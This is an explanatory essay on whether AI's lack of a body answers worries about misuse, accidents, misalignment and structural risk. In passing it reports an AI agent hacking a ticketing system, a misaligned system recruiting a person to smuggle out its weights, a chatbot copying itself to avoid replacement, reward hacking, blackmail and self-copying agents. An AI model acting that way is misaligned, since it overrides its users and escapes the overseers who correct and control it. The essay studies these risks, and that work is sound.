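# Whether embodiment objections reach AI misuse, persuasion and structural risk

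## Embodiment, grounding and the kinds of AI risk

Embodiment objections are arguments that catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely, or at least overstated, because AI systems have no bodies. Sceptics argue that a program has no drives of its own, no grounded understanding of the world and no hands, and that it cannot keep running without people to power and repair it. Today the dispute is most often about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and use those predictions to answer questions, write computer code and hold conversations.

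A chatbot without a body can still affect the physical world through the people who read its answers. Someone who asks how to replace a light switch receives text, then turns off the current, unscrews the plate and does the wiring. Harm can arise in the same way, with the chatbot supplying the knowledge and a person doing the physical work. It can also arise through bank accounts, computer networks and offices, where most of the work is already done by typing. How much a missing body matters therefore depends on what exactly the system lacks and on the kind of harm.

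### What a system without a body lacks

Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts. Stronger versions require a living body that the system itself must keep alive by feeding it and protecting it from injury. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body only in the first sense.

LLM-based chatbots are physical in that they run on computers in data centres. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan accepts this in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), but he considers them disembodied because they don't engage with the world in any of the ways that humans and other animals do. He points out that an animal perceives and acts through a single bounded body, and that it deals continuously with a lasting, spatial world that it shares with other embodied creatures.

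The difference is clearest in how such a system relates to time. An LLM produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each one separately. An operator could halt the machine between two tokens for a second or a year without changing the finished answer. A cook with a pan on the boil cannot pause like this, because the pan would boil over in the meantime.

Shanahan writes about consciousness and takes no view on risk. He limits his claim to chatbots of roughly early 2024, leaving out tool use, memory that lasts between conversations, and input other than text. Current systems commonly have all of these. He also mentions robotic embodiment and virtual embodiment (a simulated body in a simulated world) as separate cases that do not apply to the chatbots he has in mind. A model that can search the web, run code or make payments still has no body in his sense,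 but it acts on a world where prices change and people reply while it computes. The term "disembodied AI" therefore describes how a system interacts with the world and leaves open how much the system can change there.

The wider philosophical case that bodies matter to thought is known as 4E cognition, the view that thinking is embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrate all four with a blind person navigating with a white cane. The skill is embodied because it depends on the arm, and a person whose arm became shorter would have to learn it again. It is embedded because things outside the person, such as ridged paving at a crossing, support it. On the extended view, the cane is part of the ability, and on the enactive view, the person perceives the street by actively moving the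 cane through it. Much of the debate is about whether the body and its surroundings are part of thinking, as a motor is part of a car, or only help it work, as fuel does.

### Grounding, and whether it takes a body

Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the problem of how symbols get this connection, which he called the symbol grounding problem. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) frames it as the question of whether a model's internal tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens. A person who learned Hungarian only from a Hungarian dictionary would know which words go with which but might never find out what any of them refers to. For people the connection usually comes through perception and action, so one can easily assume that grounding and embodiment are a single requirement.

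Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, distinguish grounding from embodiment. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what comes next, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They chose these properties because together they satisfy five established definitions of intelligence, and they examine what each property requires.

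Ma and Narayanan argue that prediction needs no grounding, since LLMs predict human language extremely well from its statistical patterns. Motivation does, because probabilities rank continuations by how likely they are, not by which outcome is better, so that second ranking has to come from outside the symbols. Understanding cause and effect requires interaction, in which the system acts, observes what changed, and adjusts. Learning from experience combines a ranking of outcomes with a method for reaching the better ones, and programs that taught themselves chess and Go by trial and error have done this without a body. Each step beyond prediction requires an environment with consistent rules that responds to what the system does, but Ma and Narayanan see no reason why that environment has to be physical. For example, a program that runs its own code and reads the error message gets feedback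 from outside its own text.

Ma and Narayanan extend the point to survival, which some theories of life treat as the root of all intelligence. They see staying alive as one long and difficult goal among others, and think a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could play the same role. Defenders of the stronger, living sense of embodiment would reject this step.

In a thought experiment about what intelligence without a body might look like, a language model on a server keeps notes in files, writes its own software tools and moves around the internet. Someone asks it to earn a certain sum of money within a fixed time. It looks for work it can sell, such as code fixes and data processing, compares what each type of work earns, and expands those that earn more. When only a person can complete a step, such as an identity check or a bank transfer, it instructs a cooperative human,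 who follows the instructions and contributes no ideas.

Nobody has run this as an experiment, and Ma and Narayanan assume much of what makes it succeed. They assume that computing power and energy cost next to nothing, which sets aside the dependence on human upkeep that some sceptics' arguments rely on. The agent also uses the helper's body whenever it needs one. The example supports a narrower point, that the planning and the physical errands can be separated. Ma and Narayanan also say that other definitions of intelligence could lead to other conclusions.

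Ma and Narayanan make two concessions that matter for harms involving laboratories and machinery. The first is about physical intuition, the feel for how objects behave when someone grips, pours or drops them. They think a system could in theory learn it from images and sound, but they grant that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practicable way. The second is about tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A bread recipe, for example, conveys little of it. Ma and Narayanan reply that combining text with images, sound and interaction narrows the gap, but this does not show that the gap closes.

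Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. The more common view, which they trace to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is that it cannot, because a system that has only handled text has nothing to connect it to. Some philosophers have recently argued that the internal states of LLMs do refer to things in the world, partly because researchers have found representations of space and time inside them. Either answer is compatible with Ma and Narayanan's main thesis.

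### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Catastrophic risk is a broader term with no agreed threshold. It usually covers harm to a large part of the population or to the basic working of society, including harm the survivors could recover from. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

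In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a related term, "severe harm", for what they plan against. It covers incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, which they describe as a very high bar. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. The paper considers systems that would match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of *non-physical* tasks. Its definition of the danger therefore does not require bodily skill, but it does not establish that a system without such skill could cause harm on that scale.

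### Four pathways to harm

Shah and colleagues sort the ways AI could cause such harm by who, if anyone, intends it. The four pathways are misuse, accidents (which they call "mistakes"), AI that pursues goals of its own, and structural risk.

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write several thousand emails, each in the tone of the recipient's own bank. The chatbot may work perfectly. The fraudster supplies the bad intention, holds the bank account and withdraws the money.

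In an accident, the system gets something wrong and causes harm that nobody intended. For example, a self-driving car might misread a shape at the roadside and hit a cyclist. Shah and colleagues imagine a larger accident, in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it has no information that the line is due for maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, to keep severe accidents rare, as it has for accidents caused by human error.

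Most public argument about AI risk concerns AI that pursues goals of its own. Researchers call the underlying fault misalignment, meaning that the system works towards something other than what people intended. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. The system pursues the task it was given, but in a way the user would never have approved.

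Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, a system can have "goals of its own" without having an inner life. The definition covers a system that "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the system picked up in training, and even cases where training has led it to treat a harmful action as good. Whether goals in this thin sense could give a system a motive for seizing power is a separate question, which sceptics discuss at length.

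In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. An aligned system does what people want, and some people want to cause great harm. They argue that misaligned AGI would pose catastrophic risks, but also that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though in principle alignment need not have this effect. If they are right, evidence that a system has no misaligned goals does little to establish how dangerous it would be if misused.

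Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any human or AI intending that harm. Suppose AI makes it cheap for shops to record and analyse what their customers do. Each shop collects a little more data because its competitors do. No shop breaks a rule and no system malfunctions, but after some years customers have much less privacy than any of them would have chosen.

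Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) popularized the term "structural risk" in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, to the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They proposed asking whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, its source probably lies in the situation. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow off.

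Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates the logic because the trains ran as their designers had planned. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state that fears its rival could use better data analysis to find its hidden missiles and submarines. That state would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI weapons.

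They also trace causes in the other direction, from the situation to the technology. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the case a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off under pressures that a better camera would not have removed. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the programme.

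The Uber case also shows that the pathways are hard to separate in practice. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as overlapping with misuse and accident, and warns that a category reserved for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Shah and colleagues give a similar warning about their own four categories and allow that some harms may fit none of them. However, they define structural risk strictly, as harm that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's goals or one system's safety controls. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their work and decisions, is a leading candidate for this category.

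Sorting harms by intention does not specify who or what does the physical part. Sometimes a human intermediary does it, knowingly or not. At the other extreme, in autonomous physical takeover, AI seizes control for its own goals using machines it directs itself. Misalignment can also involve human help. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In that scenario, the human accomplice does any physical work needed to achieve the software's goal.

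## Four objections that start from AI's lack of a body

Sceptics raise four objections based on what they say AI lacks. They argue that AI has no motive to seize power because it has no drives (the drive objection), cannot carry out a catastrophic plan because it has no grounded understanding (the understanding objection), and cannot do large-scale damage because it has no hands (the physical-reach objection). They also argue that AI could not destroy people without losing the human upkeep it needs (the dependence objection).

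People often run these together in public argument. They rest on different premises, though, and an author who defends one may reject another.

### No living body, no drives

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) bases the drive objection on the difference between a river and a thirsty animal. A river that runs low in a drought does nothing to refill itself, while the animal looks for water. The animal is autopoietic, meaning that it continually rebuilds its own parts. It needs food and water to do this, and it dies if the process stops. Natural selection eliminated organisms that failed to keep the process going. Heylighen argues that values come from the urge the survivors inherited, towards whatever supports the process and away from whatever threatens it.

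He calls the mechanisms that carry these values "vicarious selectors," a term from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. A vicarious selector stands in for natural selection. For example, the bitter taste of a poisonous berry makes an animal spit it out before the poison can kill it. Evolution has accumulated many such mechanisms, from cell membranes, which admit food and keep out toxins, to pain, fear and, in people, social norms. With their help, people can imagine several futures and choose one as a goal.

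Heylighen finds nothing comparable in a language model. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, much as an animal takes in food and produces waste. But the centre's staff and hardware maintain that flow, which plays no part in the model's decisions. If the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. Its goals come from whoever writes the prompt. Developers and customers also select models for usefulness, which in his view favours submissive systems over domineering ones.

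His argument has four steps:

1. Living things have goals of their own because they must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, and natural selection has equipped them with drives that serve this.
2. The desire to dominate others grew out of these drives, because organisms had to compete for the same resources.
3. Language models do not maintain themselves, did not evolve by competing to survive, and take their goals from their users.
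4. Therefore language models have no motive of their own to enslave or exterminate people.

Putting a language model into a robot would not change this. A robot's body is made of hard, inert material and needs only electricity, whereas an organism dies unless it keeps countless chemical processes going. Heylighen accepts that sensors and limbs could help a system connect words to things, but doubts they would make anything matter to it. The drive objection therefore depends on embodiment in the stronger sense of having a living body, so ordinary progress in robotics does not weaken it.

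In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reach a similar conclusion without appealing to bodies. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some differences help them survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. AI models arguably meet all three, since they vary, some do better than others, and developers carry successful features over into later models.

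Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs under human breeding meet the conditions too. Breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and developers still decide which AI models to build, copy and withdraw. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Commercial competition doesn't have to reward dangerous traits either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish poor safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has so many uses and its makers understand so little about how it works. They also warn that a domesticated system can be dangerous, as people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

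A common reply to the drive objection is that a goal from training or from a user can take the place of a drive. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no wish to live. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Boudry, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026). Money, computing power and freedom from interference would likewise help with almost any task. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If it is right, the drive objection is much less reassuring, because a system with no drives of its own could still have a motive to resist shutdown or acquire resources.

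Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. In a Quillette essay he wrote alone, Boudry objects that the idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He calls it "weak and speculative" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a very similar essay on his own site.

Heylighen tries to refute it, starting with the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen replies that language models learn facts and values together, from the same human texts. He argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would suggest machinery, techniques and perhaps new materials, but not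 human flesh, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible next step.

Heylighen also argues that no machine could check every possible course of action. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30 to the power of 60 possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Real life offers far more options than chess. Any intelligent system must therefore ignore nearly everything and attend to what matters, and he thinks it needs a rich set of built-in values to tell the difference. A machine with a single goal and a plan to remove every obstacle would have to prepare for hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots and an endless list of other obstacles.

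This counts against a machine that looks for a perfect plan, but a system can seek power without finding one. The coffee robot only has to notice one obstacle, the off switch. Heylighen also describes cases that fit the reply he rejects. He acknowledges the real problem of reward hacking, in which a system learning by trial and error finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the intended job. He also imagines a chatbot that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. The chatbot takes this harmful step because it serves the user's goal, without being asked to and without a survival instinct driving it.

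The drive objection is a good reason to doubt that AI would want power for its own sake. But whether a system would seek power to complete a task depends on how developers train it, so biology cannot settle that question.

Heylighen still sees dangers in AI. Terrorists, criminals and hackers might ask a model for bomb instructions, a blackmail note or a security flaw to exploit. His remedy is to train models to refuse such requests. Users can sometimes get round these guardrails, but he expects them to become more reliable. He also worries about chatbots that please their users by confirming delusions, and cites cases of psychosis and suicide.

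His last warning is about AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread best, and the agents might compete with people for electricity. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it could be a grave danger. They also name bioweapons and AI-driven concentration of power as risks, and say their argument does not rule out a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI.

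Self-copying agents pose a problem for any version of the drive objection that relies on bodies, because a program needs only computers to copy itself. In Quillette, Boudry discusses a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish breeding, where people control reproduction, from open environments, where nobody controls it. They think evolving AI might become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry thinks this is further off than they do, but he accepts that natural selection works as well in software as in living things.

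### No bodily experience, too little understanding

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The fourth is the belief that intelligence is entirely in the brain and could in principle exist without a body. She cites research suggesting that the brain structures used for thought are closely linked to those used for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts build on physical ones, as when people speak of grasping an idea. She compares deep neural networks, the type of program used in today's AI, to a brain in a vat that takes in data without acting in the world.

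Mitchell applies this to two well-known scenarios of AI catastrophe, Bostrom's paperclip maker and Russell's superintelligent climate controller. The climate controller is told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. In her view, both scenarios assume a machine with superhuman intelligence but no basic common sense. In people, intelligence comes with emotions, desires, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world, and Mitchell thinks it is "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated".

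As an objection to catastrophic risk, the argument runs:

1. Human intelligence, including common sense, is closely bound up with having a body, emotions and a social life.
2. AI systems learn mostly from recorded data, without acting in the world through a body.
3. A catastrophic plan would require common sense in many unfamiliar situations, some of which human opponents would create on purpose.
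4. Therefore AI without bodily experience is unlikely to understand the world well enough to carry out such a plan.

Mitchell claims less than this. She ends by listing as an open question how far the parts of human thought can be separated. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report from the same year, summarises a talk in which she made a more cautious claim, that intelligence is difficult to understand without considering the body and its surroundings. That claim is about how to study minds and sets no limit on what machines can do.

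The argument is also dated. Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, before ChatGPT was released, and her evidence that AI lacked understanding came from systems that failed when conditions differed from their training data. Heylighen, who also thinks that bodies matter, now credits language models with remarkable intelligence and finds their answers almost indistinguishable from those of a person with deep and broad expertise. He keeps a weaker form of the objection, arguing that extra computing power helps with well-defined problems such as proofs and code, but much less with societies, markets or the weather, where reliable data are scarce and someone has to go out and collect them. He thinks that people with instruments and AI support do this best, and that no AI system could do it alone.

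Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022) argues differently and more broadly, against any "special" fear of AI beyond the fears people have of bridges, chemicals and other technologies. Rao says such a fear makes sense only under two conditions. The system must have experience, so that there is "something it is like" to be it, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, and that experience must exceed the human kind in some respect. Rao thinks that people who fear superintelligence argue about the second condition and skip the first. They take a measurable skill, such as how many moves ahead a program can look, and treat its growth as the growth of a mind. By that standard, he says, a printed bus timetable arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

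Rao presents having a body as one way to meet the first condition. He discusses situatedness, which means having a particular place in the world and a boundary, and embodiment, which for him means consisting of matter that the system cares about and may try to protect. He calls them "partially sufficient" for an inner point of view, but he doesn't think either is strictly necessary because there may be other routes to one. A baby's sensations are a jumble at first, but they come from a real world in which some things are near and others far, so the child can gradually sort them into self and surroundings. Rao thinks text and images from the internet lack this order, and that a model that learns from them has at best a dreamlike experience. He thinks AI is about as likely to ever justify special fear as ghosts are to turn out to be real.

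In a LessWrong comment on Rao's essay, a reader asks what would follow if researchers did train AI in robot bodies. If that produced systems that could plan, invent and recover from setbacks, Rao would need another reason to think that nobody will ever build them or that they would be harmless. The commenter, who remarks that "never" is a very long time, finds no such reason.

Another, simpler reply is that harm depends on what a system can do, even if it never gets a body. A chess program that experiences nothing still beats its opponent. Rao's first condition may determine whether there is a mind to fear, but software can empty a bank account whether or not it experiences anything. Mitchell's version is harder to dismiss because it concerns competence, but it implies that AI will fail at certain tasks, and researchers can test this task by task. Ma and Narayanan's point that a system can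 get feedback on its actions without a body also applies here.

Rao accepts what he calls "normal engineering risks". His examples include killer drones, misdiagnosed X-rays, a faulty software update that disables whole fleets of Teslas and causes pile-ups, and trading algorithms that lose billions. He puts nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world, in the same category. Someone who agreed with his whole essay could therefore still expect a catastrophe from AI, provided it happened the way other technological disasters do.

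Mitchell does not say which dangers she thinks remain. She describes AI systems as brittle, meaning that they give right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in new conditions. This brittleness can obviously cause accidents when people put such systems in charge of something important.

### No hands to do damage with

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) responds to a public statement by prominent AI experts that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The four AI researchers assume, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that is better than people at almost any cognitive task, and then ask how it could wipe out humanity.

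To answer this, they look at how one species has driven another to extinction and find three ways: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing the climate or habitat it depends on. Greater intelligence was not the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants.

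Richards and colleagues argue that AI cannot hunt people because it has no physical means of doing so. It could kill large numbers if it had independent control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand over that control. AI affects the climate only through data centres and power plants that people decide to build. Robotics might eventually change this, but Richards and colleagues expect it to advance more slowly than software, which people can copy almost instantly.

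The physical-reach objection can be stated as follows:

1. Killing people or seizing territory on a large scale requires physical action.
2. AI has no body and can act physically only through machines that people build and connect to it.
3. People have not given AI independent control of machines that could do harm on that scale, and robotics is developing too slowly to change this soon.
4. Therefore AI acting on its own cannot do large-scale physical harm.

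Much of the argument depends on the words "acting on its own", which Richards and colleagues use in their conclusion. They raise the objection that a superintelligent AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons on its behalf. They answer that society should deal with the manipulation that AI already makes possible, much of it by human scammers. They recommend teaching people how AI works and developing software against manipulation, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails and install filters to catch them.

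That may be sensible policy, but it gives no reason to think the manipulation would fail. If AI can get people to act for it, step 2 is false, because AI can then act physically through them. We need evidence about how far AI can persuade or hire people, which we can't infer from its lack of a body. The list of past extinctions has a similar gap. It describes what plants and animals have done to one another, and none of them could write to a laboratory or order from a factory.

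### No way to keep running without people

The dependence objection comes from the same essay and concerns competition for resources. Richards and colleagues point out that people supply everything AI runs on. People mine and ship the metals, make the chips, build the power plants and data centres, and lay the internet cables. An AI could do without them only if machines took over all this work, including the logistics. Until then, Richards and colleagues argue, a superintelligence would see that it needs humanity as much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. They expect evolution to favour mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides.

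Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. AI needs people to produce its power, chips and buildings, and will need them until machines run the whole supply chain.
2. A superintelligent AI would recognise this.
3. An AI that wanted to keep running would not destroy something it needed in order to run.
4. Therefore, until that point, a superintelligent AI would try to preserve humanity.

Richards and colleagues accept that their objection holds only for a limited time. They write that in a fully automated economy, an AI might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. They are reassured that this is far off, and they expect people to have the chance to step in at each stage of automation.

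Even before then, an AI system's dependence on people would give some protection against extinction, but little against a loss of human control or the deaths of a large part of the population. A system that relied on electricians would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but no reason to leave them in charge or to care about people whose work it did not need. People similarly depend on plants for oxygen, yet still clear forests.

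Richards and colleagues claim only that extinction by AI is too unlikely to rank with climate change, nuclear war or pandemics as a global priority, not that it is impossible. They see a real possibility that misuse of much less capable AI could cause massive loss of life. They suggest that unexpected behaviour by AI in an automated nuclear strike system could contribute to millions of deaths, and that this is more likely with a flawed, unintelligent system than with a superintelligent one. In this example, the poor understanding that protects people under the understanding objection endangers them.

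Their list of real risks for the foreseeable future also includes mass surveillance, economic disruption, the concentration of wealth and power, biased models, and badly designed systems in critical roles. They say the foremost risk may be people using AI to manipulate other people. None of these risks requires AI to have hands or to survive without human help.

### Accepting one objection without the others

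One can accept any one of the four objections and reject the rest, because for each we can imagine a system to which only that objection applies. An obedient AI that understands the world well and runs self-repairing robot factories might be harmless only because it has no drives. A colony of robots that mine their own metal and fight for territory might be harmless only because they can't handle unfamiliar situations. A brilliant, power-seeking program on a solar-powered satellite, able to run for decades without repairs, might be harmless only because it controls no machines. If the same program commanded an army of drones but relied on human-run factories for new chips, only its dependence on people would hold it back.

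Mitchell and Heylighen also disagree with each other. Mitchell doubts that high intelligence can exist without desires and a sense of self, while Heylighen thinks language models are already intelligent without having drives. The dependence objection assumes that AI wants to keep running, but Heylighen denies that language models do. If he is right, AI has no motive to attack people, but also none to protect them for the sake of its own power supply.

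A sceptic could still combine the two objections, arguing that AI probably wants nothing for itself and that, if it did want to survive, it would need people. This leaves out a system that pursues someone else's goal and has no stake in its own survival. Suppose a person told such a system to kill as many people as possible. The person would supply the motive, so the system would not need drives of its own. Needing people to supply its electricity the following year would not restrain it either, because it would have no interest in still running by then.

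## When an objection about bodies bears on a risk that runs through people

An objection counts against a risk only if it denies something the risk depends on. For example, a burglar's lack of a ladder protects the upstairs windows, but he can still walk in through an unlocked front door.

The four objections are that AI lacks drives, understanding, hands, and the ability to run without human upkeep. For any harm, we can ask whether the AI itself must have the missing thing or someone else can supply it. The answer may be a matter of degree, since lacking it can make a harm less likely without ruling it out.

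The general case of a human intermediary, in which a person uses AI's help to do deliberate harm, can be set out as follows:

1. Some people want to cause harm on a large scale.
2. These people can act physically, and they can see what happens when they do.
3. Some of them fail, or never try, because they lack information, a workable plan or convincing text.
4. AI can supply some of what they lack.
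5. Therefore AI can make such harm more likely.

### What the person supplies

When people use AI to do harm, they supply the motive that, according to the drive objection, AI lacks. Some defenders of the objection accept this. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue, much as Heylighen does, that AI has no urge to dominate because it did not evolve by natural selection. They describe intelligence as a means to goals that come from elsewhere. But they include "weaponization by bad actors" among the real risks, and in their worst case armies of robots fight a third world war under human command.

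Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar exception after examining a story told by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In Hinton's telling, a chatbot learned that researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server, which showed that it did not want to be shut down. The transcripts show that the researchers had told it to promote renewable energy at all costs and had given it a company email that explained the coming shutdown and how it might copy itself. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI developing a will to live and destroying people to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to". An attacker can give such an instruction just as easily.

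Melanie Mitchell, who also doubts that AI has desires, told the magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was "just role-playing".

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, also interviewed for the essay, agrees with Heylighen that caring about survival takes a body that must maintain itself. A machine with such a body would put its own existence ahead of its user's goals. Di Paolo says you probably couldn't send it to Mars, because it would object that the trip was too risky. If he is right, a system without drives is a more dependable tool for an attacker, since it has nothing of its own to protect. It may still refuse to help, but only because its developers trained it to.

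The physical-reach objection fails for a similar reason. The person can buy equipment, drive a van or withdraw cash, so the AI does not need a body. The dependence objection also fails, because the person decides whether to go ahead, and an AI system's need for electricians gives a human attacker no reason to stop. Most attacks would leave the power stations running anyway.

The case is different if the intermediary does not know what the work is for. A courier who unknowingly delivers a dangerous parcel provides the physical action but not the motive. If a human attacker hired the courier, the attacker provides the motive and the argument still holds. If an AI system hired the courier for a goal of its own, no human involved wants the harm, and the drive objection applies again. A human intermediary is therefore enough to answer the physical-reach objection, but answering the drive objection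 also requires a human who provides the motive.

### Advice from a system that does not understand

The understanding objection challenges the fourth premise. If AI doesn't understand what it is writing about, its advice may be worthless, or bad enough to ruin an attack that would otherwise have worked.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate by using them. To understand "Open the window!", a listener has to work out what the speaker wants, which involves an actual window. A system trained only on text receives the expressions but never the things outside language that they are about. Bender and Koller argue that it therefore cannot learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

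They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

At first the octopus does well, because A and B mostly exchange small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, but B used to praise messages like this one, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept the answer. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

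An attacker with an adviser like this would be in A's position. But Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems that learn from text alone. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, records of successful conversations, or computer code with examples of its expected output. Many current systems learn from more than plain text. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!", but this is weak evidence about later models. The argument is also contested, and *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, focuses on the counterarguments.

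Another part of the octopus story weakens the objection. Bender and Koller stress that it is A who makes sense of the octopus's messages. A reader can do the same with text whose source understands nothing, as people do when they cook from a recipe book. For the harm to occur, the text has to be accurate enough and suit the situation, but the system that produced it doesn't have to understand it.

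The person can also make up for some of the system's lack of contact with the world. If the first catapult falls apart, A can describe how the rope slipped and ask again. This doesn't work when the first mistake is fatal, as with the bear, or when the person can't tell what went wrong.

The understanding objection therefore still applies as a prediction about how good AI's help will be. It is most plausible when advice has to fit an unfamiliar physical situation, like the catapult, and less so when text only has to sound right, like the octopus's small talk. So it is more plausible for help with an unfamiliar laboratory procedure than for help with a fraudulent email.

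### How much the help adds

To test that prediction, we need a measure of what AI adds. Uplift, in its simplest form, is the probability of harm with AI minus the probability without it:

uplift = P(harm with AI) − P(harm without AI)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people a year try to carry out an attack. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a year. With AI, the chance rises to 0.2% and the expected number to 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. The uplift is 0.1 percentage points per attacker, or one extra successful attack a year on average. Each attacker still has a 99.8% chance of failing, so someone who watched a few of them might easily conclude that AI made no difference.

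If the understanding objection is right about a particular task, uplift will be close to zero, and it could be negative if the advice steers attackers toward an approach that fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word suggests an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead divides how well a person does with AI by how well the person does alone. In the invented example, this ratio is 2. Because a ratio has no units, it is useful for comparing studies that measure different things. But the ratio would also be 2 if the chance of success rose from one in a billion to two in a billion, which for 1,000 attackers a year would mean one extra successful attack every million years. If a person has no chance alone, the ratio becomes infinite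 however small the chance with AI is. The difference between the two chances is more useful for estimating how many extra attacks to expect.

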